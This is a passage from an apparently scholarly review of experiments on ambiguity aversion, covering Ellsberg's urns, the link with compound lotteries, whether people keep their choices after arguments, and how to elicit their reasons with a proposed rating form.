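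The effect may be large. Kuzmics and colleagues report that in an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li, about 50% of subjects made Ellsberg's choices when the payment involved no randomisation, but only 25% to 29% did when it was randomised. Here too, it made no difference whether the random selection came before or after the draw. The size of the drop is surprising, given the experiments in which few people chose a coin that was openly on offer. If subjects were hedging, roughly half of those who avoided the unknown urn did so as a means to a guaranteed chance of winning, and gave up the known urn when the payment rule provided that chance.

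Hedging could also have lowered some estimates of how common ambiguity aversion is. Suppose a coin decides which of a person's two answers to the three-colour problem counts. If she picks "black" in one comparison and "red or yellow" in the other, her overall chance of winning is one half. The two unambiguous bets, with chances of one third and two thirds, give her the same overall chance, so a cautious person has no reason to favour them. Kuzmics and colleagues raise this possibility for several studies that found little consistent aversion, including one by Binmore and colleagues.

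Hedging across questions does not explain the results for the two-ball bet. Jabarian and Lazarus paid for three randomly chosen questions, but their two-ball bet has no colour to hedge, and hedging would in any case make unknown urns more attractive. Eliaz and Ortoleva drew the chip first and then rolled dice to decide which question to pay for, so their students could have hedged by betting on red in some questions and green in others. Even so, 84% preferred the known bet to the ordinary ambiguous one.

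Kuzmics and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment with the videos by asking each person only one question that counted. But nobody faced the choice both with and without the coin, so no one can tell whether a particular student who chose white would have switched to the coin.

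## Whether the preference survives understanding and argument

Some people who turned down the better urn in these experiments may not have realized it was better. An experimenter can investigate this by testing whether people understand the bets, or by arguing against their choices and letting them choose again. A preference that someone then gives up was a mistake, while one she keeps may be terminal, instrumental or the result of a cautious decision rule.

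### Compound lotteries

A compound lottery is a bet whose odds depend on an earlier draw with known odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an urn holds 8 winning balls in 10 or only 2. The overall chance of winning is half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2, or 0.5. Economists call this calculation *reducing* the lottery. Someone who wants only the prize and can do the sum should value this urn exactly as she values one with 5 winning balls in 10.

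An unknown urn resembles a two-stage lottery, because the mix of colours is settled first and the player then draws a ball. If people avoid the urn only because they can't combine the odds of the two stages, their aversion is a mistake. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether this aversion goes together with failure to combine the odds. He had 142 people at the University of British Columbia bet on a colour from each of four urns and name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then generated a random offer, and the person sold the bet for that amount if it was higher than their price. People do best under this procedure by naming what the bet is worth to them, since a higher price may lose them a good offer and a lower one may make them sell for too little.

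| Urn of 10 balls | How many are red | Mean price, $2 prize (104 people) | Mean price, $20 prize (38 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 5 | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | 0 to 10, nothing more said | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven-ticket | the number on a ticket drawn from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 or 10, with equal chances | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The unknown urn had the lowest average price, but people also marked down the two compound lotteries. With the $2 prize, they took 18 cents off for the unknown urn, 13 cents for the eleven-ticket urn and 11 cents for the all-or-nothing urn. A dislike of unknown odds can't explain the last two discounts, because both of those urns offer an even chance of winning.

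The same people tended to do both.

| | Priced the known and unknown urns equally | Priced them differently |
|---|---|---|
| Priced the known urn and both compound lotteries equally | 22 | 1 |
| Priced those three differently | 6 | 113 |

Halevy concluded that a theory of ambiguity aversion must also explain why people fail to reduce compound lotteries. The table seems to count against the view that people want known odds for their own sake. Someone with only that preference would price the three urns with known odds equally and the unknown urn lower, and only one of 142 people did so.

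However, prices count as equal in the table only if they match exactly. Someone who dislikes unknown odds but whose prices vary by a few cents will probably be counted among the 113, and so will a careless person who finds all four urns equally good. Of the 22 people in the opposite corner, 17 priced every bet at exactly half the prize. Halevy found that the association remained significant without those 17, but that left only six people who reduced the lotteries.

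### Two ways of failing to reduce

Halevy also sorted people by how they priced the three urns with known odds, without looking at their price for the unknown urn. He put 58 people in a group whose prices moved steadily in one direction from the known urn to the eleven-ticket urn to the all-or-nothing urn. Most of them gave lower prices as the possible chances spread further apart. He put another 58 in a group that priced the all-or-nothing urn about the same as the known urn but priced the eleven-ticket urn differently. Of these 116 people, 47 had rankings that fitted neither pattern exactly, and Halevy assigned them to the closer one.

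Someone who values chances of winning with diminishing returns, as Bradley proposed, would set steadily falling prices like these. If a chance *c* is again worth √*c*, the eleven-ticket urn is worth 0.65 on average, between the known urn (0.71) and the all-or-nothing urn (0.50). Such a person may be able to reduce a compound lottery correctly and still dislike it, because the urn she ends up drawing from may give her no chance at all. People who price the lotteries differently have therefore not always miscalculated.

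The other pattern is harder to explain this way, because the all-or-nothing urn should then be the worst of the three. It makes sense if people find some bets harder to work out than others. A bet on an urn that is either all red or all black is plainly a coin toss, while a bet on the eleven-ticket urn requires averaging over eleven cases.

*Complexity aversion* means valuing a bet less because its worth is hard to work out. A complexity-averse person might believe that every mix of the unknown urn is equally likely, and avoid the urn only because she finds it hard to average over the mixes. If the difficulty leads her to underestimate her chance of winning, she is making a mistake, and should change her mind when somebody shows her the calculation. If she wants to save herself the trouble of calculating, the preference is instrumental, and should disappear when somebody does the calculation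 for her. Halevy noted that average prices followed the order of how simple the bets looked, but individuals' rankings varied too much for simplicity to explain all of them.

### What the correlation can show

Later experimenters measured ambiguity aversion and compound risk aversion more finely and calculated how closely the two are correlated. Careless answers make such a correlation look weaker than it is. If people's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at only 0.7, their answers to two equally noisy questions will correlate at no more than about 0.7, even if both questions measure the same attitude. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv (2019) developed a correction for this using repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion* (Wu, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports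 a corrected correlation of 0.86 between the two attitudes.

*Is it All Connected?* also found a particularly strong link between the two, and it sets out the reasoning behind such comparisons. If one underlying trait drives two behaviours, the behaviours should be correlated, because people who differ in that trait should differ in both. But a correlation doesn't show that one trait drives both behaviours. People who own umbrellas also tend to own raincoats, though owning one doesn't cause them to own the other.

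A correlation of 0.86 between aversion to ambiguous bets and aversion to compound bets could arise in several ways. People may be unable to do the arithmetic, in which case the aversion is a mistake. They may value having a chance of winning and dislike drawing from an urn that may give them none, which would be a terminal preference. Or they may expect to look foolish if they lose on either kind of bet, which would be an instrumental one. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to change one of the suspected causes.

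### Teaching people the arithmetic

Wu and colleagues taught one group how to reduce compound lotteries and a control group the basics of a foreign language. Then they measured everyone's attitudes to compound lotteries, to unknown urns and to bets on the prices of foreign securities. They compared three accounts of the correlation between these attitudes, which make different predictions about the effect of the lesson on compound lotteries.

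| Account | Aversion to compound lotteries | Aversion to ambiguity | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People understand compound lotteries and dislike them, and they see an unknown urn as one | stays | stays | stays |
| People avoid compound lotteries because they can't reduce them, and they see an unknown urn as one | falls | falls | stays |
| People dislike unknown odds, and the odds of a compound lottery seem unknown to those who can't reduce it | falls | stays | falls |

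The results matched the last row. In the control group, the correlation between aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to unknown urns was 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the type of lottery. That is about as high as the correlation between two measurements of the same attitude, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.77. In the group that had learned to reduce lotteries, aversion to compound lotteries almost vanished, aversion to ambiguity barely changed, and the correlation between them was no longer significant.

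Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion may be "a genuine preference in its own right". By "genuine" they mean that the aversion does not derive from a dislike of compound lotteries, but it could still derive from something else. Their experiment makes it unlikely that people avoid unknown urns merely because they can't multiply and add probabilities. But people who understood the arithmetic would still avoid those urns if they wanted known odds as protection from blame, or if they followed a worst-case rule.

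The lesson may also have worked partly by telling students what the teachers considered correct. After learning that a compound lottery is equivalent to a simple one, a student might price them equally to show that she had paid attention. She would have had no such cue for the unknown urn. Even if she mastered the arithmetic, she could reduce the unknown urn to an even chance only by also deciding that she had no reason to favour either colour and should therefore treat them as equally likely.

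Other experiments found a looser link than Halevy's. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, compared 75 students at an elite French engineering school with 40 students of other subjects, using a €50 prize. One participant made the ambiguous urn in front of everyone by drawing two hidden balls from a bag of twelve whose mix participants did not know. This made it easy to think of the urn as a compound lottery, which should if anything have strengthened the link.

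Even so, most of the people who were neutral towards ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries. Among those who did reduce them, almost a quarter were not neutral towards ambiguity. All of these were engineers, the subjects best equipped to do the calculation, and they treated a compound lottery as a simple bet but still treated an unknown urn differently. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti report a similar contrast from two further experiments in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*. More sophisticated subjects were still averse to ambiguity, but their aversion was not strongly related to compound risk. Among less sophisticated subjects, attitudes to complexity explained part of the aversion.

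People may also be better at reducing lotteries than these experiments suggest. According to *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most students and policy makers reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were simple enough. *Reduction of compound lotteries with objective probabilities* reports failures to reduce when the experimenters paid for one choice in 40, but none when each person made only one choice. Choosing one question at random for payment makes every bet part of a larger lottery, so the payment rule may have caused the failures. The rule can't explain Halevy's results, because he paid people for all four urns.

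Abdellaoui and colleagues found that people disliked compound lotteries more as the chance of winning rose. For one kind of compound lottery, the average price was €0.66 below that of the equivalent simple bet when the chance of winning was one in twelve, €1.93 below when it was one half and €3.02 below when it was eleven in twelve. Ambiguity aversion likewise tends to be weak or absent when the chance of winning is small. This may be because people respond less sharply to changes in any probability that they find hard to judge. If so, some of what looks like an attitude to ambiguity is difficulty in thinking about likelihood, and aversion to compound lotteries could overlap with ambiguity aversion without either causing the other.

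### People who understood the bets

An experimenter can also pick out people who already understand, instead of teaching them. Chew Soo Hong, Mark Ratchford and Jacob Sagi did this in *You Need to Recognize Ambiguity to Avoid It* (2017), which Ratchford summarised in RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making*. People first chose between Ellsberg's two urns, then faced an essentially equivalent but more complicated problem with decks of cards. The unknown bet paid slightly more, so indifferent people had a reason to take it. The experimenters used screening questions about the card problem to divide people into high- and low-comprehension groups.

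More than two thirds of the high-comprehension group avoided the ambiguous bet in the card problem, which is about how often people in general avoid the unknown urn in the simple problem. People in this group were younger and more educated, took longer, and wrote more about their choices. People with low comprehension chose more or less at random, although many of them had avoided the unknown urn in the simple problem.

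Ratchford reads the random choices as support for complexity avoidance. But somebody who wants to avoid complexity should lean towards whichever bet seems simpler. Random choices suggest that these people couldn't tell which bet had unknown odds, the point made in the paper's title. If confusion caused ambiguity aversion, the most confused people should have been the most averse to ambiguity.

The researchers also asked how people thought about the ambiguous bet. In the high-comprehension group, 69% preferred not to give it a probability, and 84% of them avoided the bet. The others gave it a probability, usually 50%, and only 31% of them avoided it. So about 58% of the high-comprehension group declined to give a probability and avoided the bet, and about 10% gave one and avoided it anyway. Those who declined also tended to be more reflective, educated and analytic than those who gave a probability.

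This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid ambiguity because they reason badly, but it doesn't settle why they avoid it. Declining to give a probability and avoiding the bet may express the same attitude, and some people may have described their thinking in a way that fit their choices. A person who won't say that red has a 50% chance could want known odds for their own sake, or she could want only the prize and assume the worst case because she has no single probability to work with.

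Dembo and colleagues tested for confusion in another way, by checking whether each person's choices could come from one stable ranking of the options. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, and later buys pears when apples would have been cheaper, no stable ranking explains both purchases. People who don't understand an ambiguous problem should contradict themselves like this more often than people who know all the odds. But people who divided money among assets with partly unknown odds were, on the whole, as consistent as people in an otherwise identical experiment who knew that each asset had a one-in-three chance of paying out.

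Only 20 of 154 people were perfectly consistent in the ambiguous version, but the unknown odds did not seem to make people less consistent. Even consistent choices, however, could reflect a mistake that someone makes every time.

### Arguing with the choosers

A person may also fully understand each bet but overlook the conflict between her choices. In the three-colour problem, she may not notice that the yellow balls make no difference within either pair of bets. One has to point this out to learn whether she would stand by her choices.

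Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky did so in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using both Ellsberg's problem and one by the French economist Maurice Allais. In Allais's problem, people know all the odds. An example with 100 numbered tickets shows how it works.

| Bet | Tickets 1 to 20 | Tickets 21 to 25 | Tickets 26 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first problem | €10 | €10 | €10 |
| Risky, first problem | €15 | €0 | €10 |
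| Safe, second problem | €10 | €10 | €0 |
| Risky, second problem | €15 | €0 | €0 |

Tickets 26 to 100 pay the same on both bets in each problem, so by the sure-thing principle a person should ignore them. The two problems are then identical, and she should choose "safe" in both or "risky" in both. Allais thought it reasonable to choose "safe" in the first and "risky" in the second. In the first problem, she gives up a sure €10 if she takes the risky bet. In the second, she may well leave with nothing whichever bet she takes, so she might as well try for the larger prize.

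Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people to choose in a version of Allais's problem with hypothetical prizes. Those who had obeyed the principle then read an argument for Allais's position, and those who had broken it read one for Savage's. When everybody chose again, the most common pattern of choices still broke the principle. With so few people, though, the margin of error on any percentage is up to 18 points either way.

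They also gave people Ellsberg's problem, and the violations persisted there too. This result is more relevant to ambiguity, because people are tempted to break the principle for different reasons in the two problems. In Allais's problem they want to keep a certain prize, while in Ellsberg's they want to know the odds of a prize that remains uncertain, so someone could be talked out of one violation and not the other.

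Savage himself seems to have treated them differently. When Allais put his problem to him in Paris in 1952, Savage made choices that his own theory forbids, then thought again, changed them and called the first choices an error. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia 2021) examines Savage's letters and finds that, even in private, he never denied deliberately breaking his axioms when faced with Ellsberg's urns. He continued to defend the theory as a standard for rational choice, but said he would consider revising it if his critics produced a rigorous alternative. There is no sign that his choices in Ellsberg's problem were a mistake by his own test of reflection, as his first choices in Allais's were.

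Slovic and Tversky also had people rate the arguments, which can help show why someone keeps her choice. If she finds Savage's argument weak, she has rejected the principle, at least for that problem. If she keeps her choice despite finding the argument convincing, she may be acting from habit, or she may care about something the argument leaves out.

### The same test with more people and real money

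Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test with 147 people in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, using only Allais's kind of problem. In online sessions at the University of Osnabrück, participants made 32 choices between lotteries, and the researchers paid them for one picked at random. The results before and after the arguments were as follows:

| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
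|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it at first | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it at first | 32 | 28 |

The total number of violations hardly changed, from 60 to 61, even though 65 people (44%) changed sides. More than half of those who had broken the principle were persuaded by Savage's argument, which would make their first choices mistakes in the sense used here. But more than a third of those who had obeyed it were persuaded by Allais's argument, and by the same reasoning their first choices would be mistakes too.

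The type of violation did change. At first, people who broke the principle were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern, which is "safe" then "risky", and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. Nobody had offered an argument for the reverse pattern, and most people who began with it dropped it. The reverse pattern therefore looks like a mistake that people made through inattention and corrected on a second look.

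Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But many more people started out obeying the principle, and Savage's argument did at least as well when measured by the share of each group that switched. Of the 87 people who first obeyed the principle, 31 (36%) switched. The other figures in the paper imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's pattern, so the 16 who left it were between 38% and 48% of that group.

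Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) supports Savage's view. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which general principles they wanted their choices to follow before showing them any particular problem. 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and 75% of those then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of those who had broken the principle changed their choices to fit it and 16% gave it up. About twice as many people changed their choices as gave up the principle, but about half did neither.

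The experiments' results may differ because people saw the sure-thing principle in different forms. It sounds obviously right in general terms, but less so when following it means ignoring the tickets that make a bet certain. Nielsen and Rehbeck also studied choices between lotteries with known odds, so neither experiment shows how many people would give up a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

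### Yielding, persuasion and stubbornness

People may change their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. Paying them according to their choices helps, since pleasing the experimenter can then cost them money, but they lose little when the two bets are worth nearly the same. Humphrey and Kruse argue that people who merely wanted to please would have given way equally often to both arguments, whereas 53% gave way to Savage's and 36% to Allais's. The difference shows that politeness doesn't explain all of the larger figure, but it doesn't show how much of either figure politeness explains. It could account for the same 20 or 30 percentage points of both.

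Kruse tested this more directly in her doctoral thesis (2022). Some people read only the argument against their choices, and others read the arguments on both sides, which made it less obvious what the experimenter hoped for. The two groups changed their choices about equally often. A further check would be to give some people a bad argument of the same length and tone, since anyone who changed their choices after reading it would be deferring to the author rather than following the reasoning.

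Some people might also have changed their answers the second time without reading anything. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 31 people switched from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern, and two switched to the reverse. Random changes should have been split more evenly between the two violations, so chance can explain only a few of the switches.

The result also depends on how well the experimenters write the arguments. If they put Savage's case badly, people may keep choices that they would have withdrawn after reading a better version. It would help to have a convinced supporter of each side write its case, and to check that readers can explain the argument in their own words. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Humphrey and Kruse cite on this point, notes that a person may stand by her choice simply because she did not understand the explanation. It would also be an error to treat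 rejecting the argument as proof of not having understood it, because every violation would then be a mistake by definition.

Finally, a person may keep her choice because she has already made it. Changing it in front of an economist means admitting an error, and people often prefer to look consistent. Presenting the arguments before anybody has chosen removes this reason to persist. The videos about tossing a coin, for example, came before a single choice, so nobody had an earlier answer to defend. But the experimenter then doesn't know what each person would have chosen without the argument, and must compare groups instead of individuals.

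### An argument about means

Savage's argument is good at identifying people who haven't noticed a conflict in their choices, but it gives everyone else little reason to change theirs. Someone who wants a guaranteed chance of winning can reply that the yellow balls matter because adding them to a bet on black turns a chance that might be zero into exactly two thirds. Someone who follows a worst-case rule can give the same reply. Someone who wants known odds for their own sake can reply that adding the yellow balls makes the odds known. So when people resist Savage's argument, we learn little about which of these three types they are.

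To move someone with an instrumental preference, an argument has to show that she can have what she wants without the known odds. Suppose a patient is choosing between an old treatment that cures half of all patients and a new one whose cure rate nobody knows, except that it is at least one in ten. She chooses the old treatment. Her doctor points out that she could try the new one first, and that if it failed the old one would still be available and just as likely to work. If the new treatment cures a share *q* of patients, her overall chance of a cure is then

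*q* + (1 − *q*) × ½ = ½ + *q*/2,

which is at least 55%.

This argument should persuade her if she chose the old treatment to be sure of a decent chance, and it should also persuade a patient who ranks treatments by their worst case. A patient who wants to know her odds can accept every step and still prefer the old treatment, because with the new one she would know only that her chance was better, somewhere between 55% and 100%. She might still choose the new treatment if the likely gain were large enough, as people give up other things they value for a large enough gain.

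| Why she chose the known odds | After Savage's argument | After an argument like the doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| She hadn't noticed a conflict in her choices | Withdraws the preference | Has no preference left to defend |
| To be sure of a minimum chance | Keeps it | Changes her choice |
| She ranks options by the worst case | Keeps it | Changes her choice |
| She wants to know the odds for their own sake | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless the gain is large |

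The doctor's argument covers only the ends the doctor mentions. A patient may also stay with the old treatment because she fears that her family will blame her for experimenting. She would need a different assurance, such as a promise that nobody will learn which treatment she tried first.

The new treatment's cure rate remains unknown throughout, whereas the coin toss that Kuzmics and colleagues offered their students gives a chance of exactly one half. The toss therefore provides known odds as well as a guarantee, so students had reason to accept it whether they wanted a guaranteed chance or wanted to know their chance of winning for its own sake.

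## Reasons people give and how they rate them

Arguing with someone can show whether she will give up her preference for known odds, but it often doesn't show why she had it. A researcher can also ask her why, but her *stated* reason, the one she gives, can differ from her *operative* reason, the one that produced her choice. How often they differ depends partly on how the researcher asks.

### Three ways to ask

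The simplest way to learn people's reasons is to ask them to explain their choice in their own words. Asking this way doesn't favor any particular answer, but it does imply that they had a reason. Many people who choose the urn with known odds may like both urns equally and just be breaking a tie. If a researcher asks them why, they will probably still give a reason, and "I knew the odds" is the obvious one because nothing else distinguishes the urns.

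Free-form explanations are also hard to classify. Someone who says "I knew what I was getting" might want known odds for their own sake, want a guaranteed chance of winning, be comparing worst cases, or wrongly think that the known urn wins more often. People may leave out reasons that mattered, and few will volunteer that they were afraid of looking stupid.

Asking people to pick their main reason from a list makes the answers easy to count, but the list also suggests reasons to them. A person who never thought about cheating may read "somebody might have rigged the unknown urn", find it sensible and tick it. Someone with two reasons has to drop one, and someone whose reason isn't listed has to pick another. Hardly anyone will tick "I made a mistake", since a person who knew that would want to change her choice.

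Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026), in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, asked a narrower question. People in their online experiment staked points on draws from urns described in more or less detail. At the end of a session, they picked from a list the situations that seemed most and least uncertain. Forty-two people gave 106 pairs of answers, because many came back for further sessions. Readers can compare these answers with the stakes to see whether people bet less where they saw more uncertainty. However, the questions didn't ask for reasons, and two people may have different reasons for naming the same urn and staking the same small amount on it.

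People can also be asked to rate each reason separately, for example from 0 to 6. This lets them report several reasons or none, and shows how strongly they endorse each one. But like a list, ratings suggest reasons people may not have thought of themselves, and people can easily agree with all of them. They may also rate a reason highly because it is a good reason for choosing the known urn, even if it wasn't their own.

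Researchers can limit these problems by asking people to explain their choice in their own words before showing them any list of reasons, so that the list can't influence the explanation. They can also include in the list a reason that can't be true, such as "the known urn had a larger prize" when the prizes were equal, to identify people who agree with whatever they read.

### What Yiu's participants rated

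Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, a master's thesis at the University of Hong Kong, repeated one of the 1986 experiments by Curley and colleagues and adapted two others. The sample was 855 Americans recruited online, or 804 after exclusions. Yiu reported support for three reasons for avoiding the unknown bag: people expect it to be biased against them, expect to regret choosing it, and expect others to judge their choice. In the 1986 paper, *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, only other people's judgement changed what people chose.

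Yiu and the psychologist Gilad Feldman planned the study as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, the same reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports their conclusions. Peer Community In accepted the plan in June 2022. No second review or journal version appears to have followed, so the thesis is the only source for the results.

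Participants were randomly assigned to one of four versions, and each participant chose once between two bags of chips. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter reviews*, the hostile version described the mix in the unknown bag as "likely to be distributed in a biased manner against you". In 1986, Curley and colleagues had instead asked people to imagine filling the bag themselves and to say whether they could bias it against a player whatever colour the player picked.

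Yiu and Feldman measured other-evaluation on a scale from 0 (not at all justifiable to others) to 6 (highly justifiable to others). Participants also rated how ambiguous each bag seemed and how confident they were about any bias in the unknown bag. Everyone answered the check questions for all four versions and so read about every suspected motive.

In PCI Registered Reports' *Stage 1 Review for Revisiting the psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, the psychologist Hayley Jach objected to the plan's hostile wording because it gives people information about the odds. Anyone who believes it should avoid the bag, even if they don't mind ambiguity. Yiu and Feldman replied that the wording reveals neither the actual odds nor the direction of the bias. But "against you" does state a direction, so Jach's objection seems right. The hostile version can show how people respond to a warning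 about a cheat, but not how many would have suspected cheating without the warning.

The thesis abstract gives the size of each effect without naming the two things it compares, though the figures rule out some possibilities. For hostility the effect is Cohen's *h* of 2.66, which measures the gap between two proportions *p* and *q*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p* − 2 arcsin √*q*.

The largest possible *h* is 3.14, for 100% against 0%. Any two proportions with an *h* of 2.66 are at least 94 percentage points apart, such as 99% and 2%. The figure can't be the effect of the warning on people's choices, because even if everyone who read the warning avoided the unknown bag, fewer than 6% of the others could have avoided it, and Yiu found that people tended to avoid it without any warning. The figure must reflect near-unanimity about something. Perhaps almost everyone agreed that the bag in the hostile version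 was biased, or almost everyone who read the warning took the other bag. Neither would show that people ordinarily avoid unknown bags because they suspect a cheat.

The effects for regret and for evaluation by others are very large, with Cohen's *d* of 1.43 and 1.41, so the averages compared were about 1.4 standard deviations apart. But the preference they are supposed to explain was modest, with Cramér's *V* of 0.18. If that figure compares people's choices with an even split, about 59% of them took the known bag. People therefore seem to have agreed much more about the reasons for avoiding the unknown bag than about whether to avoid it. That would make sense if they were judging what counts as a good reason, and not only reporting their own.

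### Endorsing a reason without acting on it

A participant who rates the known bag as highly justifiable to others may have chosen it for that reason, or she may have chosen it for another reason and noticed that it was easy to justify only when she read the question. Similarly, a man who buys a car because he loves the colour can sincerely agree that it is safe and that safety is a good reason to buy a car.

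The 1986 and 2022 results are therefore compatible. Yiu's participants might have expected to regret losing on the unknown bag, but still have made the same choice without that expectation. Or the 1986 experiments may have failed to change how much regret people expected. Ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

People can also act on a reason without endorsing it, especially if admitting it would defeat its purpose. Someone who chose the known urn to avoid looking foolish may not want others to know they worry about that. The DVD experiment by Trautmann and colleagues offers some evidence of this, since some people who had kept their favourite film secret seem to have claimed afterwards that they had wanted whichever film they got. The people who care most about other-evaluation could therefore rate it too low.

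### What people know about their own choices

Even people who are trying to be honest may not know why they chose as they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study they describe, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

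Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories about what makes things attractive. If so, an observer with the same theories would give the same explanation. Researchers can test this by asking other people to guess how a typical chooser would rate each reason. If the guesses match the choosers' own ratings, the ratings may not reflect any special knowledge of why they chose as they did.

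However, the position of a pair of stockings is not anyone's reason for buying them. The shoppers failed to report a cause, and they might have done better at reporting a motive. The study is most relevant to people who are close to indifferent between the urns. Such a person might take the known urn because the experimenter described it first, and she will probably say that she liked knowing the odds. Researchers should therefore put most weight on the reasons given by people who sacrificed something for the known urn.

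People also explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied this with an effect called choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants missed the swap and gave reasons, and some pointed to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

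A fluent, specific explanation is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason led to the choice. But this doesn't show that people are usually wrong about why they make real choices. They may remember their reasons when they have them, and invent reasons only when a trick leaves them with none to remember.

The best evidence that people do know something about their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants chose among options that differed in several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers separately estimated the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also gave a fully correct description of how they had chosen, two to three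 times as many as would be expected from guessing. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

These results come from controlled settings in which people could see the attributes they were weighing. A choice between urns is similar in that the odds are in plain view, so people can probably report correctly that known odds attracted them. But the description of the urns doesn't mention blame or regret. Even if people reported exactly how much weight they gave known odds, that wouldn't show whether they valued them as an end or a means. A woman looking for a flat, for example, may know that she cares about being near the station. To find out why, an estate agent could ask whether she would still care if she worked from home.

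Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued for combining what people say with other data. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their 1984 defence of verbal reports with Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism. Answers to questions like the estate agent's are easy to combine with other data, because a researcher can change the circumstances and see whether the person behaves as she said she would.

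### A short rating form

A form for ambiguity aversion could use the same kind of question. It should ask people to suppose that the unknown urn is certain to be at least as good as the known one, but leave its exact odds open. The item "I would still choose the known urn if both won equally often" is less useful. Someone who took the known urn because she thought it won more often should disagree with it, but so could someone who wants known odds for their own sake, because if both urns win equally often, she knows the odds of both.

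This form is for people who have just chosen a known urn with 49 winning balls in 100 over an unknown urn, when they could choose the winning colour and the prizes were equal. They rate each statement from 0 (not at all true) to 6 (completely true). The table shows the answers expected from a person with only one of the motives, rules or errors listed at the top.

| Statement | Wants known odds for their own sake | Wants a guaranteed chance | Wants to avoid being judged | Ranks by the worst case | Thinks the known urn wins more often |
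|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would still choose the known urn if the other one certainly held at least as many winning balls. | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| I compared the urns by the lowest chance of winning that each might give me. | Low | High | Low | High | Low |
| I would not mind which urn I used if I already had a separate ticket with an even chance of the same prize. | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
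| I would not mind which urn I used if nobody could ever find out what I had chosen. | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| I would not mind which urn I used if I learned that the unknown one was no worse on average. | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| I chose the known urn because its prize was larger. | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The separate ticket satisfies a person who wants one decent chance of the prize, but not a person who ranks every bet by its worst case. A person who fears judgement should give a low rating to the statement about an urn that is certainly as good, as long as onlookers know that it is, because they could hardly blame her for choosing it.

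The last statement identifies people who agree with everything. So does a high rating for both the first statement and the one about averages, because an urn that is certain to be as good as another is also no worse on average.

Researchers can write similar statements for other ends. To test for regret, they can ask a participant whether she would still mind using the unknown urn if she never learned what it had held. Another end is relief from an unpleasant question. *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* (Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, 2020) presents a theory in which people avoid ambiguity when they dislike thinking about what the odds might be, and seek it when they enjoy doing so. To test for this, researchers can use the statement "I would not mind which urn I used if I could bet without having to think about what was in it". This is more useful than asking whether the unknown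 urn makes her uncomfortable, because someone who wants known odds for their own sake may also feel uncomfortable without them. But that person should still prefer the known urn even when she doesn't have to think about the other one.

A person who rates every statement low has a reason that the form doesn't cover. For example, she may value each increase in her chance of winning less than the one before, as Bradley proposed.

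The form is weakest at detecting mistakes, because to rate the statement about averages, she has to predict how she would react to an explanation she hasn't heard. Researchers should give her the explanation after the form and let her choose again, because her second choice is better evidence than her rating.

The form asks about one particular choice because answers to broader questions may have little to do with it. PCI Registered Reports notes preliminary evidence, from Jach's own research, that people's general tolerance of ambiguity, as measured by a questionnaire, has little apparent relation to their choices between Ellsberg's urns. Psychologists who study that trait use "ambiguity" for anything complex, unfamiliar or insoluble, so someone who enjoys strange cities and difficult films may still want to know the odds of a bet. Yiu and Feldman also planned to test this relation, but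 the near-zero correlations in their reply to the reviewers don't confirm that it is weak, because they calculated them from simulated data before anyone had taken part.

### Checking the ratings against choices

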